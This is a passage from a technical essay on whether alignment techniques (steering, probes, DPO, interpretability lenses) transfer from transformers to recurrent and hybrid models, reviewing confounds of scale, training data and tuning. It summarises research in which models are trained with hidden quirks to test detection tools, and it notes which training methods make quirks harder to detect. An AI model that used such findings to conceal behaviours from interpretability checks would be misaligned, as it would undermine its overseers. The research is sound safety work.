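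That label overstates the result. If two features activate equally often, a J of 0.35 means that they share 2J/(1 + J), or 52%, of their activations, and even the best pair in the study (J = 0.411) would share only 58%. Wang and colleagues used dictionaries of equal size for Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M and found that more than 30% of Pythia's features had a Mamba match with a correlation above 0.95. Correlation and Jaccard similarity are different measures, but a maximum J of 0.411 is still surprisingly low.

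Scores in this range could even arise by chance. Two unrelated features that are each active on a fraction p of tokens have an expected J of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.35 when p is 0.52. Autoencoder features are supposed to activate far less often, but Nagaraj and colleagues counted every activation above zero, so a poorly trained autoencoder could produce such rates. Scoring random pairs of features would show whether chance explains the results, but they leave that check to future work. They also derived the 0.35 threshold from the scores themselves.

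The unequal dictionaries distort the comparison in both directions, as Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge. Pythia's larger dictionary offers more candidates for each Mamba feature, which raises the best scores. Mamba's smaller dictionary may force unrelated patterns to share a feature. Nagaraj and colleagues describe a Mamba feature that responds to timestamps, slashes in web addresses and hyphens. They suggest that the limited recurrent state causes this, but a small dictionary could too.

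A comparison between two transformers of different sizes would have helped. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, using equal dictionaries and random pairings as a baseline. It measured similarity differently, so its scores can't be compared with these. Running the Jaccard procedure on the same two Pythia models would show how much similarity is lost when size changes but architecture doesn't. Even then, similar features would be indirect evidence of transfer, because the Mamba-130M study didn't test steering or any other alignment technique.

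### A ranking that reverses between 60M and 1B

Small models can also give the wrong ranking of architectures. Merrill and colleagues trained several designs at seven sizes with the same data and optimizer settings. The table gives the models' average scores on mathematics, code and question answering in bits per byte, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text, so lower is better. Each hybrid has three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

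| Architecture | 60M | 100M | 190M | 370M | 600M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 1.037 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.781 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.146 | 1.036 | 0.941 | 0.843 | 0.787 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 1.130 | 1.012 | 0.921 | 0.828 | 0.772 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.080 | 0.990 | 0.895 | 0.795 | 0.761 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 1.077 | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.799 | 0.754 | 0.717 | 0.669 |

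Pure Mamba-2 was level with the transformer or slightly ahead up to 190M, slightly behind from 370M, and clearly behind at 1B. The Mamba-2 hybrid led until 760M and then fell behind. Pure Gated DeltaNet stayed ahead at every size, but its lead shrank from 0.075 to 0.005.

Much of the reversal depends on the last column, where the transformer improved by 0.065 between 760M and 1B, about twice as much as Mamba-2. Each figure comes from a single training run, so an unusually good transformer run could explain some of that improvement. The actual parameter counts also differ within each column. *Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers* (Koledoye, Unachukwu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which pure Mamba models with 8 billion parameters matched transformers on standard language tasks but lagged on recall. The series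 is stronger evidence that small-scale rankings are unstable than that Mamba-2 always loses at scale.

These experiments measured prediction and did not test any alignment technique, but they are relevant to transfer tests because many techniques depend on what a model has learned. A technique might gain 1 point on both a transformer and a Mamba-2 model at 60M, where neither has much of the behaviour, and then gain 20 points on the transformer and 12 on Mamba-2 at 1B. The small test would show perfect transfer, and the larger one a gap of 8 points. A gap at 60M could also vanish by 1B. A result at one small size is therefore weak evidence about large models unless researchers repeat the test at several sizes and see a steady trend. Even then, a trend found for Mamba-2 may not hold for Gated DeltaNet.

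### The size gap today

Large hybrid models are no longer lacking. Kimi K3 is 40 times the size of Llama 2 70B, so in a careless comparison, the effects of the hybrid's larger size could now be mistaken for effects of its architecture.

Purely recurrent models remain much smaller. Merrill and colleagues included two among their open-model baselines, Falcon Mamba and xLSTM, each with 7 billion parameters. Their training also differs widely. Qwen 3 8B, a transformer of similar size, used about 19 times as much training compute as xLSTM. On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, xLSTM scored 11.4%, close to guessing, while Falcon Mamba scored 24.5% and Qwen 3 scored 50.1%. A probe for the knowledge that MMLU Pro covers could produce scores near the floor on xLSTM, even though its parameter count makes it look comparable to Qwen 3 8B.

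## Can training data and post-training explain a failed transfer?

A technique that works on one transformer can fail on another, and training alone can cause the failure. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave several transformers mathematics problems and forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while that of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 41.6% to 22.2%. The two models have the same architecture and size, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training on mathematics.

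The transfer gap between them is 34.4 points (15.0 − (−19.4)). If Qwen2.5-7B had been a recurrent model, the same gap would have looked like strong evidence that the technique depends on attention.

### Random rewards that help Qwen

The study's main experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach refusal and instruction-following, but mathematics is easier to score. Shao and colleagues replaced the usual reward with others that depended less on correctness, and measured how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

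| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin flip for each answer) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards worked almost three-quarters as well as correct ones. On Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, random and wrong-answer rewards mostly left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, though correct rewards still helped OLMo. The researchers also tried two methods from other groups, one that rewards a model's majority answer on the test questions and one that trains on a single example. Both worked on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, did nothing for the others.

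Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to a behavior learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code while solving problems, even though it cannot run the code, and it is much more accurate when it does. Other models either never write code for these problems or write it badly.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when forced to use Python |
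|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | n/a | 36.8% | −21.6 |

(The paper's own table puts Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code at 35.0%. Only the 28.0% given in its text fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

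After training with random rewards, 95.6% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code. On average across the rewards, 58.3% of the model's improvement came from problems on which it switched from prose to code. When the researchers rewarded answers only if they also avoided the word "python", the reward for boxed answers stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. OLMo2-7B-SFT had got worse with the rewards for boxed answers and wrong answers, but with the added condition it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points from them, respectively. So a training method that had apparently failed to transfer to OLMo started to work once it discouraged the model from using code.

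Switching to code explains only part of the drop. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, so moving the rest to code should have lowered its score by about 2 points, but forcing it to use Python lowered it by 19.4. The unfamiliar opening sentence must have hurt its performance in some other way.

### How could a coin flip teach anything?

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with others to the same problem. If answer i receives reward r_i, its advantage is

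A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. When rewards are assigned by coin flip, every answer's advantage averages zero, so training should not push the model in any particular direction.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops it from rising. A token with probability 0.5 hits its limit at 0.6. Clipping therefore restricts increases for less likely tokens more than for likely ones, and random rewards end up strengthening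 whatever the model already tended to do. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the gain was no longer reliable.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. In its runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without it. Chen and colleagues argue that the model's starting ability matters most. In the earlier study, ordinary Llama models got worse with random rewards. In theirs, random rewards raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. That run used no clipping and later collapsed, but a clipped run also improved. The distilled model was allowed longer answers than Qwen, which may have helped, but the result reversed without any change of architecture.

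*Mirage or Method?* reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of models and tasks. It finds that surprising results of this kind depend on whether the pretrained model can already do the task, as measured by the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Results also depend on the algorithm. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards could raise or lower performance considerably under GRPO and a related method, but left it flat under two other reinforcement learning algorithms.

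### Memorised questions and low starting scores

Wu and colleagues propose another explanation for Qwen's gains, that its training data contained the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem to complete. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. Neither model reproduced any of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer set. Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these problems, but random rewards gave no reliable benefit.

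*Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, suggests that Qwen's developers trained on versions of the test questions with the same wording but different numbers, and not necessarily on the exact questions. Memorisation cannot explain everything, however. Chen and colleagues saw no similar gain in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have memorised the test.

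The same problem could affect alignment tests. Most of the steering and probing questions in use are public, and a model released in 2026 is more likely to have been trained on them than one released in 2023. A new hybrid might then appear to respond well to a technique because its developers collected its training data later.

The starting scores are also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official and standardised evaluations. In most of the papers, the reported score before training was too low, and in quite a few the trained model did worse than a properly evaluated starting model. One cause is a prompt format that doesn't match the model's earlier training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the accuracy of its base models, which had never trained on chats.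 Part of the apparent gain from training came from learning the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original team, reports that a prompt irrelevant to the task improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result by 19.4% over the default prompt.

This affects the transfer gap because the effect D subtracts the starting score. An artificially low starting score on the transformer inflates D there, which makes the new architecture seem to fall short.

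The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with correct rewards, but random rewards could supply 21.4 of those, so only 7.7 points depended on the rewards being correct. Researchers testing whether this technique transfers should compare the 7.7 points with the equivalent figure for the other model.

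### Techniques act on what training put there

Researchers disagree about how random rewards work, but most of their explanations involve something the model learned earlier. Alignment techniques similarly depend on earlier training.

Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model sometimes shows. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of answers and the model writes 16 answers per problem, the chance of seeing it at least once is

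1 − (1 − p)^16

For code in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, p is 0.65, so the behaviour is almost certain to appear. If p were 0.01, it would appear for only about 15% of problems. If p were 0, the behaviour would never appear, so training could not strengthen it.

Steering has a similar weakness. If nobody trained a model to refuse, the difference between its activations on refusing and complying answers may mostly reflect how the answers are worded, and adding that difference to its activations will do little. This could be why Paulo and colleagues found that steering affected refusal less in RWKV than in Llama 2 7B Chat.

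Even an equally good vector can have unequal effects. Suppose that a model shows a behaviour with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and that steering adds 1 to x. (Real models are messier, but probabilities do flatten out near 0 and 1 in this way.) A model that starts at p = 0.50 moves to 0.73, a gain of 0.23. A model that starts at 0.02 moves to 0.05, a gain of only 0.03. The push inside the two models was the same, and a researcher would still measure a transfer gap of 0.20.

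Probe results depend on training data too, and matching the amount of text isn't enough to control for it. Two models trained on equal amounts can encode different facts if one was trained on more science and the other on more code.

### Matching on behaviour strength

One remedy is to compare models that show the behaviour equally often before anyone applies the technique. For refusal, researchers would measure how often each model refuses a fixed set of harmful requests, then adjust the training of one or both until the rates agree. Before applying the steering vector or probe, they would confirm the match on new requests and check that neither model has started refusing harmless ones. In the example above, both models would start at the same p, so an equal push would produce an equal change.

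*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this remedy in transformers. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have an odd or harmful behaviour, so that they know what an interpretability technique should find. The study used three harmless quirks. The researchers trained one group of models to treat eight false claims about baking cakes as true, another to favour Italian dishes whenever food came up, and a third to bring up submarines in military contexts.

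For each quirk, the researchers trained models in seven ways. The first, which they call integrated training, added the quirk to the preference data from OLMo's original post-training and reran the DPO stage. The other six started from a finished model and used DPO, example chats, or synthetic documents such as news articles, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. Applying all seven methods to OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B gave 42 models. Another 14 repeated the OLMo cake models with the training data in a different order, and 5 used newly generated data for the submarine quirk, for a total of 61.

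Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data to match the models. The table shows how often the models displayed each quirk on 435 relevant prompts.

| Quirk | OLMo before training | OLMo after | Gemma before training | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% | 2.8% | 28.7–31.7% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% | 2.8% | 9.2–14.7% |
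| Submarines | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% | 15.2% | 72.2–78.2% |

The submarine row leaves out models trained on synthetic documents. Szablewski and colleagues excluded them from their main results because the OLMo versions revealed the quirk in their ordinary output. On unrelated prompts, the remaining models showed their quirks at most 1% of the time.

The match for Italian food is looser than it looks. From the starting rate of 3.0%, one OLMo model gained 6.2 percentage points and another gained 11.5, nearly twice as much. Sampling error could account for some of the difference.

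### Large differences after matching

The researchers tried to uncover the quirks with four main techniques. They used an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They also used steering, amplifying the difference in activations between the quirky model and its original, then having a second language model guess the quirk from the resulting text. The other two techniques were the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers.

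All four methods gave widely different results for models with similar quirk rates. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time in models with integrated training. These models also ranked lowest or second lowest under steering in nearly every comparison. The logit lens was an exception on the Italian food quirk.

No simple rule predicted which of the other methods would hide a quirk best. In eight comparisons on OLMo, adding unrelated data clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice, and made little difference four times. Newly generated training data generally made the submarine quirk harder to find, even with the same quirk and training method. Changing only the order of the training data had little effect on detection of the cake quirk, the only quirk tested this way. That quirk was hard to detect in any case,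 so scores near the bottom of the scale may have hidden some variation.

The researchers trained another 96 models on text that a quirky model had written, using Gemma to teach OLMo and OLMo to teach Gemma. The oracles' accuracy averaged 16.3% on those that learned from one of the 61 trained models, compared with 41.1% on directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest this may be because ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the activations, while a model's own writing does not.

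Differences in post-training could easily confound a transfer test. If a transformer's developers trained a behaviour directly and a recurrent model's developers copied it from another model's outputs, that difference alone might make activation oracles do 25 points worse on the recurrent model, even if both models showed the behaviour equally often.

#### OLMo and Gemma as different architectures

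Szablewski and colleagues list architecture among the factors that affect interpretability, based on a comparison of two transformers, OLMo and Gemma. The training methods ranked similarly in the two models for the Italian food quirk but quite differently for the cake quirk. The models come from different developers and differ in pretraining data, post-training and design details, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences changed the rankings.

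The result is still a useful baseline for transfer tests. Switching transformer families changed which models looked easy to interpret, even with similar quirk rates. A change of the same size between a transformer and a hybrid would therefore not be evidence about attention or recurrence.

### Equal behaviour may need unequal training

Matching models on behaviour can require training them on different amounts of data, which introduces another difference between them. Suppose that a transformer refuses 80% of harmful requests after training on 2,000 examples, and that a recurrent model needs 6,000 examples to reach the same rate. Training both on 2,000 examples would leave them with different starting rates. Training the recurrent model on 6,000 would equalise the rates, but three times as much refusal data would have shaped its activations. That could make refusal easier to detect or steer,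 and the comparison would then understate any real weakness of the recurrent model. Szablewski and colleagues faced a version of this problem because they had to use different learning rates and amounts of data to equalise their models.

Matching can also remove part of the effect of architecture. If recurrent models learn refusal more slowly, a developer deciding whether to use one needs to know that, but a test that first brings every model to 80% will not show it.

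Researchers could first test both architectures after the same post-training, as Ai2 did when it applied the Olmo 3 recipe to a hybrid, and then repeat the test with the behaviour rates matched. A gap that appears only in the first test probably reflects how strongly each model learned the behaviour. A gap of similar size in both tests is harder to attribute to training, but results from a single training recipe would still be weak evidence, because *The Model Organism Lottery* found that results varied considerably between recipes.

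That study is limited to models with about a billion parameters and quirks much simpler than deception or deliberate underperformance. Each quirk also has only one target rate. The more frequent quirks tended to be easier to find, but frequency varied only between different quirks, so the study cannot isolate the effect of behaviour strength. Training the same quirk to rates of, for example, 20%, 50% and 80% would measure that effect directly. Doing so in both a transformer and a recurrent model would show whether a technique's success rises with behaviour strength in the same way for both.

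## Were the settings tuned for transformers?

Often they were. Nearly every alignment technique has adjustable settings, and the usual values come from years of experiments on transformers. A researcher who copies those values to a recurrent model tests only one configuration of the technique, which may suit that model badly.

Any technique that trains the model needs a learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. If the rate is too low, the model barely changes in the time available, and if it is too high, training damages what the model had already learned.

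DPO also needs a penalty, β, which controls how far the model may drift from its frozen starting copy. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus the same amount for the rejected answer. For a given β, the strength of DPO's push on that pair is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(βm))

With β = 0.1, a common choice, this falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.12 when m reaches 20. With β = 0.5, it falls to 0.12 when m reaches 4. At the same learning rate, a recurrent model may take fewer or more steps than a transformer to reach a given m. A β that works well with a transformer's learning rate and training length may therefore work badly for a recurrent model.

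Researchers who use LoRA must choose which weights its small added matrices will modify. A common choice is attention's query and value matrices, which a pure Mamba model lacks. A hybrid model has them, but only in a few layers. In Qwen3.5 397B-A17B, this choice would modify 15 of 60 layers and leave the weights of every recurrent layer unchanged. A weak result could then be mistaken for evidence that recurrence makes the alignment technique less effective.

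Steering needs a strength and a layer, neither of which carries over reliably from one model to another.

### Equal settings or equal tuning?

Equal settings means that both models get the same values. Equal tuning means that researchers search for good values on each model with the same effort, usually measured by the tuning budget, the number of configurations they try. These two policies can give very different transfer gaps. Suppose that a technique raises a safety score by these amounts:

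| Learning rate (invented example) | 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the transformer | 18 | 27 | 30 | 26 |
| Gain on the recurrent model | 9 | 28 | 12 | 0 |
| Transfer gap | 9 | −1 | 18 | 26 |

Using the transformer's best rate, 0.0001, for both models would give a gap of 18 points, while choosing the best of the four rates for each model would reduce it to 2.

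In *TransXSSM*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3-style transformer, Mamba-2, the hybrid Jamba and their own new hybrid from scratch on the same text. The paper describes the training conditions as identical, with a learning rate of 0.0003 for every 320M model and 0.0002 for every 1.3B model. At 1.3B, the average benchmark scores were 50.4 for the transformer, 49.1 for Mamba-2, 51.1 for Jamba and 52.4 for the new hybrid. Because each size was trained at only one learning rate, the results can't show whether Mamba-2 scored 1.3 points below the transformer because of its architecture or because the rate suited it less well.

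### Earlier disputes about tuning

The same problem arose before transformers dominated language modelling. By 2017, several newer recurrent networks had apparently overtaken the LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997. Melis and colleagues (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retested them with large-scale automatic tuning and found that the standard LSTM outperformed the newer designs. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently found that a well-tuned ordinary LSTM could beat more complex designs. Some of the apparent progress in architecture had come from differences in tuning. The older design was the under-tuned one in those comparisons, but in a transfer test today it is more likely to be the newer design.

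Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) took the opposite approach in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They tested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase, deliberately kept the settings almost entirely fixed, and found that most changes did not help. They argued that a useful change should not depend much on the settings, and that if poor tuning explained the failures, at least a few of the changes should have happened to work well with the shared settings.

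The argument from luck is weak if good settings are rare. Suppose 40 changes would each help at 5% of settings. About two would help at any one shared setting, so a researcher who tested only that setting would conclude that most changes fail.

Narang and colleagues also tried tuning one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Its loss after 65,536 training steps was 2.40, against 2.182 for the plain transformer. They tried 25 configurations, and only two improved on the first result. The better one reached 2.265, closing 62% of the gap. But the improvement came from applying the block 2 times instead of 16 and making the model slightly larger, so tuning had also changed the design being tested.

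Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications. (They count 20 because they include the unmodified baseline.) They trained all the models with one recipe, including a learning rate of 0.0003. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two modifications were clearly better than the baseline after correction for the number of tests. One of those two, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. Each run broke down soon after the learning rate peaked, so an obvious next step would be to try a lower rate.

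Zhao and colleagues do not tune each method separately, because that would reintroduce the confound they set out to remove, unequal effort. They accept that the methods that failed might work with a different recipe. In their tests, Attention Residuals lowered the average score by 6.1 points at 1.2B parameters and 6.7 at 3B, yet Kimi K3, a leading model, uses the design at 2.8 trillion. Scale, tuning or differences in implementation could each explain the discrepancy.

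Fixed settings are reasonable for testing whether a change is worth adopting without further work. But a transfer test is usually meant to show whether a technique can work on another architecture at all, and one failure with a transformer's settings is poor evidence that it can't.

### A narrow range of learning rates

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, provide the clearest evidence that the choice of learning rate distorts comparisons with recurrent models. They carried out more than 3,000 training runs on small models, which had to memorise and recall pairs of tokens. After reading "A 6 I 9 C 7", for example, a model might have to give the partners of C and A. The hardest version had 64 pairs in a sequence of 512 tokens.

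Two-layer attention models solved the task across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena, two alternatives to attention, scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly within a narrow window. Arora and colleagues had earlier tested more widely spaced rates, which could miss that window. Researchers had also concluded that recurrent models could solve the task only when their width roughly matched the sequence length. With a finer search over learning rates, Mamba solved sequences much longer than its width.

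After tuning, Hyena still trailed attention at small widths, so the results do not fully support Okpekpe and Orvieto's broader thesis that transformers and state-space models differ mainly in how easily they train.

Their copying test shows that a model's shape needs tuning too. A 12-layer transformer with 150 million parameters copied strings perfectly, while a Mamba of the same depth and width, with only 80 million parameters, scored 0%. Doubling Mamba's depth brought it to 150 million parameters and raised its score to 16%. Widening it to the same parameter count instead raised its score to 100%. A researcher who matched the models' sizes by adding layers would have wrongly concluded that Mamba copies poorly.

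Not all recurrent models were this sensitive. Mamba-2 was slightly more stable than Mamba, and DeltaNet was about as stable as attention. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that Mamba's forgetting causes the difference. Mamba multiplies its memory by a decay factor at each token. If that factor were 0.95, only 0.6% of a signal would remain after 100 tokens. The training signal that links distant tokens fades in the same way. DeltaNet has no decay factor, but Gated DeltaNet does, so it may be less stable than DeltaNet.

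These results come from small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks. Alignment researchers more often fine-tune an already trained model, where the range of workable learning rates may be wider or narrower. The results still make it risky to conclude from one failed DPO run that preference training does not work on Mamba.

### Scaling rules that fail for state-space models

Searching for a learning rate on a large model takes a lot of compute, so developers often tune a small model and scale the result. A widely used rule for this is the maximal update parametrization, or µP. A unit in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Under Adam, the usual type of optimizer, one step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η. These movements tend to reinforce one another, so the unit's output changes by about ηn. To keep that change constant as the layer gets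 wider, µP makes η proportional to 1/n, so a rate of 0.008 at width 256 becomes 0.001 at width 2,048.

Vankadara, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Feature Learning in Structured State Space Models*, proved that the theory behind µP does not cover state-space models such as Mamba. The theory assumes that the entries of a vector in a very wide network are statistically alike. The entries of Mamba's recurrent state are not, because each starts with a different rate of forgetting. Entry number n forgets at a rate proportional to n, and for large n the contribution of a new input to that entry shrinks roughly as 1/n. In simplified form, the squared length of the state is then proportional to

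1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds about 1.64, however many entries the state has, but µP requires the squared length to grow in proportion to the number of entries. On this simplified account, the typical size of an entry shrinks as the state grows, from 0.31 with 16 entries to 0.08 with 256.

The corrected rule changes both the initial weights and the learning rates. For example, a developer might make a Mamba model four times as wide and keep its state the same size. Under plain gradient descent, µP would then reduce the learning rate for the matrix that controls what enters the state to a quarter of its old value, and the corrected rule would reduce it to half.

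The practical harm from using µP on Mamba is less certain than the theory suggests. Vankadara and colleagues trained small Mamba models on Wikipedia text. Performance got worse beyond a certain width with standard scaling, but improved steadily with the corrected rule. µP also did much better than standard scaling, and its best learning rate also seemed to carry over between widths. The corrected rule's main advantage over µP was stability at high learning rates.

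Gated DeltaNet needs another scaling rule because its state is a full matrix and separate weights control its gates. Liu and Gu (2026) derived one in *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*. Under their rule, the learning rate for the gates' weight matrices should shrink with the square root of the width, while the rate for the gates' single-number parameters should grow with it. In their pretraining runs, the best learning rate carried over between widths under this rule but not under standard scaling. A hybrid may therefore need different scaling rules for its attention and recurrent layers.

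A poor rule for scaling the learning rate with model size can create a false trend. If the rule suits transformers at every size but gets further from Mamba's best learning rate as the models grow, the transfer gap will widen with size. Merrill and colleagues used the same optimizer settings for every design, so a growing mismatch could account for part of Mamba-2's relative decline between 60M and 1B parameters.

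### Equal trials with unequal chances

Giving both models the same number of trials does not give them the same chance of success. If a share p of the settings in the search range works, then n random trials find at least one working setting with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is 0.30 for a transformer and 0.05 for a recurrent model, and the technique improves either model by 20 points at a working setting and by nothing at any other. The true gap between the two models' gains at their best settings is then zero.

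| Trials per model | Transformer succeeds | Recurrent model succeeds | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 83% | 23% | 12.1 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 64% | 7.2 |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 92% | 1.5 |

A little tuning makes the false gap larger than no tuning does, because the transformer benefits first. The transformer needs 9 trials for a 95% chance of success, while the recurrent model needs 59.

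The formula assumes random trials, but many researchers use values evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, such as 0.00001, 0.0001 and so on up to 0.1. A window that covers 30% of the range on that scale is wider than the gap between values, so at least one of the five is certain to fall inside it. A window that covers 5% is only a fifth as wide as the gap, so the chance of hitting it is about one in five. Trying values in between raises that chance, but repeating the same five with new random seeds does not.

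The search range also matters. If researchers centre it on values that suit transformers, the recurrent model's best setting may lie outside it, and running more trials won't help. If the best result is at the edge of the range, they should extend the search.

Working only in a narrow range of settings is also a real property of an architecture. A developer who can do only five training runs has good reason to prefer a model that works with most settings. Melis and colleagues recommended that papers identify models that perform well only in a narrow range. It is a mistake to describe a technique as impossible on recurrent models when the evidence shows only that it is harder to tune.

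### Curves of expected best score

A single best result hides how much searching it took. Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score for every budget up to the number of trials actually run. The calculation needs no extra training. Arrange the N observed scores from lowest to highest as v₁ to v_N. The expected best of n random trials is then the sum, over every k from 1 to N, of

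v_k × [(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n]

The part in brackets is the chance that the best of the n trials is v_k. For example, suppose four settings gain 12, 13, 14 and 15 points on a transformer, and 2, 4, 6 and 20 points on a recurrent model.

| Expected best gain (invented example) | 1 trial | 2 trials | 4 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 13.5 | 14.1 | 14.6 |
| Recurrent model | 8.0 | 11.5 | 15.4 |
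| Transfer gap | 5.5 | 2.6 | −0.8 |

The transformer leads with a small budget, and the recurrent model leads with a larger one. The recurrent model's last figure is 15.4 rather than 20 because the formula allows the same setting to come up twice, so the curve tends to understate the best score near its right-hand end. Four trials are far too few in practice, since the whole reversal depends on one score of 20.

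Dodge and colleagues found such reversals in real comparisons. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple classifier) and a convolutional neural network to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with fewer than about 10 trials, but the neural network did better with more. In another comparison, the best of three ways to represent words changed as the budget rose from under two hours to about a day and then to ten days. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a reply to Dodge and colleagues, also warns that a small budget can favour a smaller model and a large budget a bigger one.

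In an alignment test, the curve should show the gain from the technique rather than the final score, and researchers should choose settings on different questions from those used to measure the gain. The compute needed for a long curve depends on the technique. Trying ten steering strengths at each of 32 layers gives 320 configurations without any retraining, whereas each new learning rate or β for DPO requires another training run. Steering studies can therefore run many trials, but they need to count them carefully, because a search over every layer gives a 64-layer model twice as many trials as a 32-layer one.

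## Was the technique applied at the right place in the model?

A researcher can search every layer and still miss the right place to apply a technique, because most techniques also specify a component and a token position. *Nudging Hidden States* (2026), for example, computes steering vectors from a model's last few layers at the final token of the prompt. A recurrent model also has last layers and a final token, but it may store the relevant information elsewhere. A technique that edits the output of attention can't be applied directly to a pure Mamba model, which has no attention.

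The table lists rough counterparts.

| Place | Transformer | Mamba | RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of all layers | Residual stream | Residual stream | Residual stream |
| Output of the part that moves information between tokens | Attention output | Block output | Time-mix output |
| Output of the part that processes each position | Feed-forward output | None | Channel-mix output |
| Memory of earlier tokens | Keys and values | Recurrent state | Recurrent state |

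These matches are approximate. A Mamba block combines the functions of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, so its output corresponds partly to the output of each.

A test confined to the residual stream can miss information that a recurrent model holds in its state. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) applied the Jacobian lens to both the residual stream and the recurrent state of several Mamba models. The prompts required an unstated intermediate step, and a score from 0 to 1 measured how reliably the lens recovered it. On Mamba-2, the score for order-of-operations problems was 0.460 in the residual stream and 0.795 in the state. For typo correction, the scores were 0.303 and 0.706. The state scored higher on all six kinds of task.

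Reading both places together usually worked better still. The extra numbers available to the lens alone don't explain this, because the combined score on multi-step questions fell from 0.679 to 0.431 when the researchers scrambled the order of the numbers in the state. Editing was less successful than reading. Changing the intermediate concept often made the model output that concept instead of the answer that should have followed from it. Wang and Reid also caution that their models differ in training, scale and ability, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of architecture.

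### Where to compute a refusal direction

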